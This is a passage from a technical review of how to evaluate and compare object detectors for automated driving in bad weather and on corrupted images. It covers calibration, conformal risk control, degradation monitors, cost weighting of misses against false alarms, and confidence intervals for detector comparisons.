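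Calibration scores also depend on the threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues found that most recent studies measured calibration on boxes scoring at least 0.30 but computed AP from up to 100 boxes per image, so the two results came from different sets of boxes. When they varied the threshold, Cal-DETR, a detector that includes calibration in its training, beat a simple rescaling of scores at 0.30 but was clearly worse at all other thresholds. They recommend choosing a threshold separately for each detector and measuring both accuracy and calibration on the boxes that remain.

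For fog, Taylor and colleagues cite the same paper's result on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to clear street scenes. Isotonic regression cut a version of the localisation-aware calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detections themselves worse.

Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each of a detector's boxes is real, and found that its estimates became too low in real fog. On ordinary road scenes from BDD100K, the estimates were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 percentage points. In fog images from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9% were real. A user who discarded every box below 9% would therefore lose some worth keeping.

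### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that starts from the number of misses a user will accept. The user sets a miss budget α, such as 20%, and the method finds the highest threshold that keeps expected misses within the budget. For each of n labelled calibration images, let L_i(τ) be the share of objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. The chosen threshold is

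$$\hat\tau=\max\left\{\tau:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha\right\}$$

The added 1 is the miss share for the next, still unlabelled image if the detector misses every object in it. With 100 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average miss share on those images can be at most 19.2%. With 20 images, the limit is 16%, and with fewer than four, no threshold can qualify.

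The guarantee requires the calibration images and the next image to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one large pool satisfy this. The proof is short:

1. Imagine that the tester knew the next image's true miss share and used it in place of the added 1. The true share is at most 1, so the resulting threshold τ* would be at least as high as the chosen one.
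2. Because of exchangeability, the next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images. Its expected miss share at τ* is therefore their average, which is at most α.
3. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the expected miss share at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

The method requires no assumptions about how the detector works or whether its scores are calibrated, but its guarantee holds only on average over images and possible calibration sets. A single foggy image can have far more misses than the budget allows. Each image also counts equally, so missing the only pedestrian in one image affects the average as much as missing all twenty people in another.

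The formula doesn't limit false alarms either, and some budgets for missed objects are impossible to meet. If a detector never draws a usable box around 15% of the objects, no threshold can keep misses to 10%.

Weather easily breaks exchangeability. Fog lasts for minutes or hours, so the next image in a foggy drive isn't a random draw from a pool of mostly clear images. A version of the guarantee covers data that shift, but it adds a penalty that grows with the difference between calibration and test images. Taylor and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows the size of this penalty.

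### What did it cost to restore the miss budget at night?

Taylor and colleagues measured what happens when exchangeability fails. They used YOLOv8x, trained on COCO and left unchanged, with a miss budget of 20%. Much of their preprint describes planned experiments, but the results below come from completed runs.

The first test used DAWN, which contains real traffic photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow. Each of 200 random splits divided the images into a calibration half and a test half. With a single threshold chosen on all weather types together, the detector missed an average of 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits. Separate thresholds for each weather type kept the average miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

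In the second test, on BDD100K, a detector with its threshold chosen on clear daytime images missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, depending on the weather. Thresholds chosen on night images brought the miss rate back within the 20% budget but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image. At ten images a second, that is at least 430 false positives per second, too many for a vehicle to act on the output.

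Keeping the miss rate within 20% produces so many false positives partly because 20% is close to the lowest miss rate the detector can reach. In these tests, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest the software kept. Staying within 20% therefore means keeping most of the boxes that the detector can barely distinguish from background. The labels also include small and distant objects, so a limit that applied only to people within braking distance would probably produce far fewer false positives.

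If darkness had only multiplied all scores by a constant, lowering the threshold would have restored daytime recall without raising false alarms above the daytime level. The preprint doesn't give the daytime false-alarm rate for the same 20% budget, so the share of the loss that comes from a score shift is unknown. That rate would be as useful for a safety test as the two night figures the preprint reports.

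Separate thresholds for each weather type mattered much less when Taylor and colleagues no longer fixed the share of misses. They instead fixed how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and minimized the total of the two errors weighted at that rate. Separate thresholds then gave totals between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of one shared threshold. This is consistent with the earlier result if detecting another person in bad weather adds so many false alarms that accepting more misses gives a lower total. Whether a vehicle should accept more misses depends on how heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm.

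A vehicle with a separate threshold for each weather type also needs a way to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera image alone, but their estimators failed to identify fog.

### Recognising a degraded image

Blur often lowers a detector's scores, so low scores can be a sign of degradation. But an image without confident boxes may show thick fog or just an empty road. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the scores of the three most confident boxes in each image and used the average to flag images that contained none of the kinds of object the detector was trained on. In more than 94% of pairs made of one such image and one ordinary image, the ordinary image had the higher average. This percentage is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 50% for random guessing.

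The confidence score is a much weaker signal for degraded images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested it with several detectors on COCO images with the standard corruptions. In the main comparison, its AUROC was about 53% at severity 1 and at most 78% at severity 5.

They propose a separate monitor that measures image quality from the detector's internal features:

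1. A small added network turns the features from several layers of the detector into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. In training, software applies random chains of blur, noise, compression and other faults to clean images. The network learns to give similar embeddings to different scenes with the same faults, and different embeddings to images with different faults.
3. The average embedding of clean images serves as a reference point.
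4. In use, the monitor flags an image if its embedding lies too far from the reference. The user sets this limit on clean images, for example so that it flags 5% of them.

The detector's output doesn't change, and the monitor adds only 0.67 milliseconds per image. With YOLOv10-m as the detector, Becker and colleagues report these results on COCO images with mixed corruptions:

| Severity | AUROC | Degraded images overlooked, if the monitor flags 5% of clean ones | Clean images flagged, if it catches 95% of degraded ones |
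|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 26.3% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The monitor looks worse at these operating points than its AUROC suggests. At severity 1, catching 95% of the degraded images means falsely flagging more than half of the clean ones. The monitor is still far better than confidence scores. With 5% of clean images flagged, the confidence score with the highest AUROC at severity 5 missed 53% of the degraded images at that severity and 90% at severity 1.

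If the vehicle in the ten-image example lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 whenever this monitor flagged an image, its recall on blurred images would rise from 0.5 to 0.87 (0.737 × 1 + 0.263 × 0.5), using the share of images the monitor fails to flag at severity 1. With the share for severity 5, recall would rise to 0.96. On clean images, false flags would add 0.05 false positives per image. This is the best case, because blur only lowers the scores in the example. Becker and colleagues did not test changing the threshold. They suggest other responses, such as taking a new image, cleaning up the current one or switching to another detector.

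A flag alone also doesn't show which way to move the threshold. A user might lower it in haze, which reduces the scores for real people, but raise it if noise adds false boxes. Embeddings of different corruptions form separate clusters, so the monitor might be able to identify the type of fault, but the published error rates only cover distinguishing clean images from degraded ones.

The monitor recognises some distortions much better than others. At severity 1, its AUROC is above 99% for Gaussian noise but only 55% for extra brightness. In a second set of distortions, it can't tell darkened images from clean ones at the first four of five severity levels (AUROC 48% to 51%). Becker and colleagues show that the distortions it recognises more easily also tend to lower the detector's AP more (rank correlation 0.85), so the ones it misses may be mostly harmless. However, they measured harm by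 AP, which wouldn't change if all the detector's scores dropped uniformly.

Results in real weather are weaker. On three sets of road images with heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 91%. Adding simulated weather to the monitor's training raised the range to 72–97%. For light snow, it raised the AUROC from 51% to 81%. Becker and colleagues had removed ambiguous images, such as wet roads without visible rain, from two of the three sets. A vehicle on the road would encounter such conditions too, and would need a threshold for them.

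## How should misses and false alarms be weighed in a safety comparison?

A vehicle that lowers its threshold in haze finds more people but also brakes for more things that aren't there. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth, a number written here as λ. At λ = 20, one miss is as bad as twenty false alarms. Once someone has chosen λ, a tester can combine the two error rates into a single weighted error per image. Which detector does better can depend on λ. The weighted error also doesn't show which person the detector missed or for how long, so some researchers measure those directly.

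### The cost of an image and the rule for a single box

The cost of an image is λ times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. For a test set with ρ objects per image, a miss rate m and f false positives per image, the average cost is

$$C=\lambda\rho m+f$$

Suppose a miss counts 20 times as much as a false positive (λ = 20). With 2 objects per image, a miss rate of 25% and 0.1 false positives per image, the weighted error per image is 20 × 2 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 10.1.

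The same cost leads to a rule for single boxes. Let p be the probability that a box marks a real object.

1. If the vehicle keeps the box, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
2. If it discards the box, it misses an object with probability p, so the expected cost is λp.
3. Keeping the box is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ λp, which gives

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

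The cutoff is 0.5 if a miss is as bad as a false alarm (λ = 1), 0.091 if it is ten times as bad (λ = 10), and 0.0099 if it is a hundred times as bad (λ = 100). Someone who holds the last view should act on boxes that are wrong 99 times out of 100.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, and most detectors' raw scores aren't calibrated. Taylor and colleagues propose the rule for driving in bad weather, using the probabilities from their separate model, so the vehicle doesn't need to recognise the weather. Those probabilities were too low in real fog, so the rule discards too many boxes there. Near the cutoff for λ = 10, 17% of the boxes were real, so discarding one gives an average loss of 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, compared with 0.83 for keeping it.

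Taylor and colleagues have planned but not yet run the main test of the rule, which compares its cost with that of a single threshold. In an interim comparison of two versions of their probability model, adding data from inside the detector lowered the cost by 2.8% on ordinary road scenes, but by only 0.5% on photographs of fog, rain, sand and snow.

Calibrated probabilities also let a vehicle estimate its number of false alarms without labelled images, by adding up 1 − p over the boxes it keeps, where p is the probability that a box is correct. It can't estimate all its misses this way, because a person without any box has no probability to add.

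An engineer who prefers a single threshold can choose it without calibration by counting the misses and false alarms at each threshold on labelled images and picking the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of the two.

### Lines of equal cost

Solving the cost formula for the miss rate gives all the operating points that have the same cost C:

$$m=\frac{C-f}{\lambda\rho}$$

On a plot of miss rate against false positives per image, operating points with equal cost lie on a straight line with slope −1/(λρ). Lower lines mean lower costs, so the best operating point is where the detector's curve meets the lowest line that touches it. With 2 objects per image and λ = 1, accepting one more false positive per image is worthwhile only if the miss rate falls by at least 50 percentage points. At λ = 20, a reduction of 2.5 points is enough.

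A threshold can be the best choice for some λ only where the trade-off curve bulges towards the origin. Suppose a detector misses 25% of objects at 0.1 false positives per image, 24% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. The middle point lies above the straight line between the other two, so it isn't the best choice at any λ. Ruling out such points makes it easy to store the best threshold for every λ. Taylor and colleagues needed only 258 switch points for a training set with 3.34 million boxes.

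These lines are straight on linear axes but bend on the logarithmic plots that pedestrian benchmarks use, so a reader can't use a ruler on the published curve to find the point with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

Consider two invented detectors and a test set with 2 objects per image. Detector A does better when the user allows few false alarms, and detector B does better when the user allows many:

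| FPPI | A: miss rate | B: miss rate | A: cost at λ = 1 | B: cost at λ = 1 | A: cost at λ = 20 | B: cost at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 55% | 0.81 | 1.11 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 1.40 | 1.16 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

At λ = 1, both detectors are cheapest at 0.1 false positives per image, and A has the lower cost, 0.60 against 0.66. At λ = 20, both are cheapest at 1 false positive per image, and B costs less than half as much as A. The ranking changes where A's cost at 0.1 equals B's cost at 1:

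$$0.5\lambda+0.1=0.16\lambda+1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda\approx2.65$$

A fixed summary also favours A or B without showing which λ it corresponds to. The arithmetic mean of the three miss rates favours A (28.3% against 30.3%), while the geometric mean, the kind of average used in the log-average miss rate, favours B (23.1% against 27.1%).

The cost formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but a vehicle may be unable to drive with 1 false positive per image. If the vehicle can tolerate at most 0.1, A is better at every λ because it misses fewer objects at both permitted operating points. A tester should therefore set the maximum false-alarm rate before comparing costs.

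Corruption can also change the ranking. Suppose both detectors keep their best clean thresholds for λ = 20. Haze then raises A's miss rate from 20% to 25% and B's from 8% to 30%, while false positives per image fall to 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The weighted error total is 10.8 for A and 12.5 for B, so A is better in haze. If only 2% of images are hazy, B's average total is still much lower, at 4.4 against 9.0. A manufacturer could reasonably choose B and keep the vehicle off the road in haze, but only if the report gives separate results for the two conditions.

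### Which object did the detector miss?

A car coming straight at the vehicle is more dangerous than one driving away, but an ordinary miss count treats them the same. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight between 0 and 1, based on three quantities: its current distance d, the distance r at which it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction, and the time t until then. The user sets a maximum for each, beyond which it no longer matters:

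$$\kappa_d=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right)$$

The values κᵣ and κₜ use the same formula with r and t. The object's weight combines all three:

$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

The weights used limits of 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for passing distance and 8 seconds for time. One detector missed a car right beside the vehicle, and that car had a weight of 0.98. It also missed distant cars on harmless paths, which had weights of 0.

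The formula gives some objects more weight than seems warranted, because one high value is enough to produce a high weight. For example, a car 45 metres away might be closing at 1 metre per second on a collision course. It is beyond the distance limit and won't arrive for 45 seconds, so κ_d and κₜ are both 0. But κᵣ is 1, so the car gets the full weight of 1.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to redefine recall and precision. Let κ be an object's weight computed from its true position and speed, and κ′ the weight computed from the detector's estimates. Then

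$$R_S=\frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa+\sum_{FN}\kappa}\qquad P_R=\frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa'+\sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

Safety-weighted recall, R_S, falls most when the detector misses dangerous objects. Reliability-weighted precision, P_R, falls most when the detector puts false boxes where they would make the car brake. Both have a maximum of 1. Critical average precision is the area under the curve they form.

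Safety-weighted recall can hide a miss if it uses estimated weights in the numerator and true weights in the denominator. Suppose two cars each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector finds one but misjudges its speed and gives it a weight of 1. The recall is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, although the detector missed the other car. Using true weights in the numerator as well would give 0.5.

Nine detectors were tested on the cars in nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. Two detectors used only cameras and seven used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When a box's centre had to be within 0.5 metres of the car's true centre, the rankings by critical average precision and AP differed in 567 of the 1,500 combinations. When the centre could be up to 4 metres away, they differed in 1,425.

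These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because many of the detectors were nearly tied. In an example that Ceccarelli and Montecchi picked from the combinations with the largest differences, the detector with the best AP (0.874) lost first place to the runner-up (0.872) when they were ranked by critical average precision (0.884 against 0.891). Weighting didn't reverse the large gaps in AP. Under the 0.5-metre limit, the camera-only detectors had APs of 0.12 and 0.17, against at least 0.68 for the others, and they stayed in the last two places in every combination.

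A tester can also weight errors by the importance of the object. If a miss counts λw times as much as a false alarm, where w is the object's weight, the cutoff for a box becomes 1/(1 + λw). At λ = 20, the vehicle should keep a box with w = 1 if its probability is at least 4.8%, but a box with w = 0.1 only if its probability is at least 33%. If a false alarm in the same place is also weighted by w, the weights cancel and the cutoff returns to 1/(1 + λ). Distant boxes should therefore have a higher cutoff only if a false alarm there does more harm, relative to a miss, than one nearby.

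### How long does a miss last?

Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 20 of 100 images, taken at ten images a second. One misses every fifth image, and the other misses 20 in a row. Both receive the same penalty for their misses, but the second loses the pedestrian for two seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels almost 17 metres.

Software that combines several images can correct isolated errors. Suppose it accepts a detection that appears in at least three of five images. If a detector finds a person in 80% of images and its misses are independent, the person will pass this test 94% of the time. A false box that appears at random in 5% of images will pass only about 0.1% of the time. If errors last for many images, as they may in haze, combining images hardly helps. A report should therefore give the longest run of misses for each person, or at least the number of runs longer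 than the vehicle can tolerate.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a pass-or-fail test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in the CARLA driving simulator. Five detectors processed the images, and the researchers averaged their confidence scores for the sign after setting any score below 0.20 to zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and stay at or above that level for the rest of the approach.

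Their 972 initial scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs. Fog and a low sun harmed detection most. Many scenarios passed, but Vassilev and colleagues describe selected failures instead of giving an overall failure rate:

- In clear weather with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average was almost zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 metres.
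- On a rainy night with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, and reached 0.75 about a metre later.
- In heavy rain and fog with a tree in front of the sign, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, dropped again, and became stable only at about 8 metres.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, the average stayed high from 28 to 12 metres, then fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering at 7 metres. The stopping distance was about 6 metres, so a test that checked only that point would have missed the drop. At 25 miles per hour, the average was zero at the stopping distance of about 19 metres because none of the five detectors found the sign. A safety system that looks for disagreement between detectors would therefore not have caught the failure.

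The test is too lenient in rain, because it keeps the dry stopping distance in all conditions. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient μ:

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,\mu}$$

At 48.3 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on a dry road with a friction of 0.75 and 51 metres on a wet road with a friction of 0.25. A detector that first finds the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass the test, but the car would not stop in time.

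The average is also strict in a way that may not matter for a real vehicle. If one of the five detectors misses the sign, the other four need an average score of 0.94 to bring the overall average up to 0.75. Because the researchers recorded only the score for the real sign, a detector that reported stop signs everywhere would pass easily.

### From how far away is detection reliable?

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure the distance at which a detector stops being reliable. For each image, they multiply the confidence score of the best box by its IoU with the true box. They then estimate how the average and the spread of this product y change with distance, and define

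$$\mathrm{PCD}=\max\{x:\ P(y_x>y^*)>p^*\}$$

This measure is the greatest distance x at which the detection quality y exceeds a chosen level y\* with more than a chosen probability p\*. Assuming that y follows a bell curve at each distance, its average must be above 0.5 when y\* and p\* are both 0.5. If p\* is raised to 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the average must be above 0.63. A larger standard deviation raises this minimum, so a detector with erratic scores gets a shorter distance.

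Their dataset has 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track with artificial rain, at distances from 4 to about 250 metres. They give the rain rate as 64 millimetres per hour in the main text but as 20 and 40 in the supplement, so it isn't clear how heavy the rain was. This table gives the distance for detecting the car in metres, averaged over a range of y\* and p\*:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
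|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR had the longest distance on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP had the shortest on the clear day and the longest on the rainy night. Ordinary AP also showed Deformable DETR's steep decline, falling at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.95 on the clear day to 0.13 on the rainy night, the lowest of the five. The 16 experiments also covered the pedestrian and networks that outline objects, and in 11 of them the new measure broadly agreed with conventional ones. It disagreed about the best detector on a rainy night, where DyHead had a higher AP than GLIP (0.36 against 0.29) but a much shorter distance.

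Distances in metres are easier to compare with a braking distance than AP is, but the averages in the table aren't suitable for that because they combine strict and lenient thresholds, just as AP combines useful and useless operating points. An engineer would need the distance at the thresholds the vehicle uses. Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for pedestrian emergency braking, where early detection matters most, and high ones where false alarms could disrupt the steering.

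The measure doesn't limit false alarms, though, because the researchers kept only the highest-scoring car or person box in each image. Lowering the thresholds therefore lengthens the distance without showing any increase in false alarms. The measure also records only the farthest reliable distance. A detector that is reliable at 80 metres but loses the car between 50 and 40 metres would still score 80, but it would fail the stop-sign test.

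### Testing the whole driving system

Detection errors affect people on the road only through what the vehicle does. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested two networks on 32 kinds of image change, each at five intensities. SegFormer labels every pixel of a street image as road, car and so on. DAVE-2 steers a simulated car and controls its speed directly from camera images. DAVE-2 drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, which gives 50 drives per kind of change.

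For SegFormer, they measured IoU between labelled areas instead of boxes and averaged it over the classes. The table shows eight of their results:

| Image change | SegFormer IoU | Udacity: success | Udacity: left the road | Udacity: ran out of time | Donkey Car: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 66% | 1 | 16 | 98% |
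| Frosted glass | 0.62 | 70% | 15 | 0 | 94% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 35 | 0 | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 4 | 1 | 52% |
| Swapped, inverted or averaged colour channels | 0.50 | 24% | 38 | 0 | 82% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 13 | 4 | 88% |

Snow hardly affected SegFormer, but it made the Udacity car leave the road in 35 of 50 drives. Impulse noise did the most damage to SegFormer and almost none to the driving. So a corruption can leave one network almost unaffected and make another fail. This doesn't prove that a perception score is a poor guide to driving, because DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's output. Results from one simulator may not carry over to another, since the same snow effect caused only two failures in Donkey Car.

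The success rate also doesn't distinguish safety failures from reliability failures. In Udacity, JPEG compression had a lower success rate than frosted glass. But 16 of its 17 failures were cars that took too long, while all 15 with frosted glass were cars that left the road. If leaving the road is ten times as bad as being late, the total penalty is 26 for JPEG compression and 150 for frosted glass. Even a test of the whole vehicle therefore needs a weight like λ.

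### Who chooses λ?

The main objection to a cost per image is that λ is a value judgement. Tests can measure how often a detector misses people and raises false alarms, but someone has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person. A company could also choose a λ that favours its own detector.

Even standard scores that seem neutral involve this judgement. The F1 score, for example, combines precision and recall into one number, and Taylor and colleagues show that choosing a threshold to maximise it is the same as choosing a particular λ. On their driving data, that λ was about 1.8 for F1 and about 6.2 for F2, which gives recall more weight. Anyone who tunes a pedestrian detector by F1 on such data is therefore using 1.8 as the value of finding a pedestrian, which few people would defend.

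Part of λ is also measurable. Suppose one in 10,000 missed boxes leads to a collision, one in 100 false boxes makes the car brake needlessly, and society considers a collision 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The average harm from a miss then equals that of 10,000/10,000 = 1 needless stop, and the average harm from a false box equals 1/100 of a needless stop, so λ = 100. Driving data could supply the two probabilities, so only the comparison between a collision and a needless stop would be a value judgement.

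Testers can handle the remaining disagreement by reporting the results over a range of λ. Taylor and colleagues plan to report recall, precision and false alarms at λ = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. For the crossing detectors, the lowest costs at those values are:

| λ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 41.0 | 17.0 |

If a manufacturer, a regulator and a pedestrians' group all set λ at 3 or more, they can agree on detector B without agreeing on an exact value, provided the vehicle can handle 1 false positive per image. If some of their values are below 2.65 and others above it, better measurements of these two detectors won't settle the choice.

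## How far can a measured difference be trusted?

Testers estimate a detector's error rates from a limited number of images, usually with one trained copy of the detector and often with simulated weather. Different images, a second training run or real fog could each change the result, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two detectors.

### One false alarm in 1,000 images

Suppose a detector draws one false box in 1,000 images, so its measured rate is 0.001 false positives per image (FPPI). If false boxes occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A tester can then work out which expected numbers μ are compatible with seeing one:

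1. At the lower limit, one or more false boxes would appear only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 0.025.
2. At the upper limit, at most one would appear only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 false boxes per 1,000 images, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

| False boxes in 1,000 images | Measured FPPI | 95% interval |
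|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00003 to 0.0056 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0048 to 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.081 to 0.12 |

Measuring a rate of 0.001 as precisely as the last row measures 0.1 would take 100,000 images. Comparisons between detectors are also unreliable when there are few false boxes. Two detectors with equal true rates would split six false boxes five to one, or more unevenly, 22% of the time, so such a split is weak evidence that one detector is worse.

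Zero observed misses also leave the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is m, a detector finds all of n independent objects with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a detector that finds all 300 pedestrians in a test could still miss 1% of pedestrians in general. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% at the same 5% level takes about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss.

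The pedestrians in a test set have to be independent cases, and in video they rarely are. The orchard benchmark has 76,662 images with people, but they show only eleven different people. If each person counts as one case, detecting all eleven would only rule out a miss rate above about 24%.

For larger counts, *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for precision and recall at a fixed threshold. With an observed share p̂ among n boxes or objects, and z = 1.96 for 95%, it is

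$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A detector that finds 90 of 100 apples has a recall of 0.90, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.94. The formula for this interval treats each apple as an independent trial, but apples in one photograph share the same light and focus, so such intervals are probably too narrow.

### An interval for the whole curve

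At ten images a second, 1,000 images are only 100 seconds of video, and one lasting mistake, like the tree stump in the orchard example, can add dozens of false boxes. For sequences of m images whose errors have a correlation r within each sequence, n images carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With ten sequences of 100 images and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 images are worth about 92.

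The bootstrap handles this without a formula for the correlation. It imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For a miss-rate curve, the steps are:

1. Run the detector once on every image, match its boxes, and group the images by recording.
2. Draw recordings at random until there are as many as in the original set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some recordings come up twice or more and others not at all.
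3. Pool the boxes from the drawn recordings, counting a recording's images and boxes twice if it came up twice, and compute the curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. At each FPPI, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the miss rates. Together these form a band around the curve.

The same draws give an interval for average precision (AP), the log-average miss rate or a weighted error. *Geo-vision* (2026), a study of classifying damage to vehicle parts, resamples whole groups of related images this way, with 10,000 draws.

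COCO-C has 375,000 images but only 5,000 different photographs, each in 75 degraded versions. To compute confidence intervals, a tester should therefore resample the photographs and keep all 75 versions of each together. Resampling the 375,000 images separately would make the intervals far too narrow.

The bootstrap can't produce an error that never occurred in the test. If no false box scored above 0.9, none will in any draw, and the interval for the false-alarm rate at that threshold will have zero width. The 3/n rule gives a more realistic limit in that case. Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable with only a few recordings.

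*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that such intervals treat the system as fixed and reflect only the choice of test data. It recommends refitting a calibrator in every draw if the calibrator was fitted on the test data. A threshold chosen on the test images also needs to be chosen again in every draw.

### Two detectors on the same corrupted images

Some pedestrians are hard for every detector. If two detectors run on different images, one may get more of the hard cases. Running both on the same images mostly cancels the effect of these cases on the measured difference.

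Suppose detectors A and B process the same 1,000 pedestrians, each at a threshold that gives 0.1 FPPI:

| | B finds | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A finds | 780 | 20 |
| A misses | 50 | 150 |

Detector A misses 20% of pedestrians and detector B misses 17%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 1,000 pedestrians, the 95% interval for the difference would be 3 ± 3.4 points, which includes zero. Because both detectors saw the same pedestrians, only the 70 that one detector found and the other missed contribute to the difference, and the interval narrows to 3 ± 1.6 points. With video, the tester draws recordings as before, computes both detectors' curves from each draw, and collects the differences between them. The same method works for comparing one detector's results on clean and corrupted copies of the same images.

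A tester should run both detectors on identical corrupted images, with the same noise pattern and random fog. Saving the corrupted images ensures this, but the result then depends on one random draw. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with new draws, especially if the software picks one corruption at random for each image, because the draw then also determines which street images get fog.

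Testing all 75 combinations of corruption and severity can also produce false findings. If two detectors were equally good everywhere and the tester checked each combination at the 5% level, about four would still show a "significant" difference. *Geo-vision* makes three planned comparisons and widens their intervals from 95% to 98.33%, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%.

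### Variation between training runs

Training starts from partly random numbers and uses the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different detectors. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) measured this variation by adding simulated fog to road images from the Waymo Open Dataset and training each version of their detectors three times.

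A detector's average precision (AP) can vary more between training runs in fog than on clear images. Faster R-CNN, trained on all 270,000 clear images, had an AP of 33.5 on clear test images, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points between runs. In simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres, AP was 26.4 and the standard deviation was 0.71. With a tenth of the training images, the standard deviation rose from 0.30 in clear weather to 1.42 in fog. This pattern didn't appear at every training-set size, and the standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three runs.

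These figures are large enough to cast doubt on small gains. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 1.0 points. So the 0.7-point gain on COCO-C that Yang and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN could be due to chance if it came from one run of each version.

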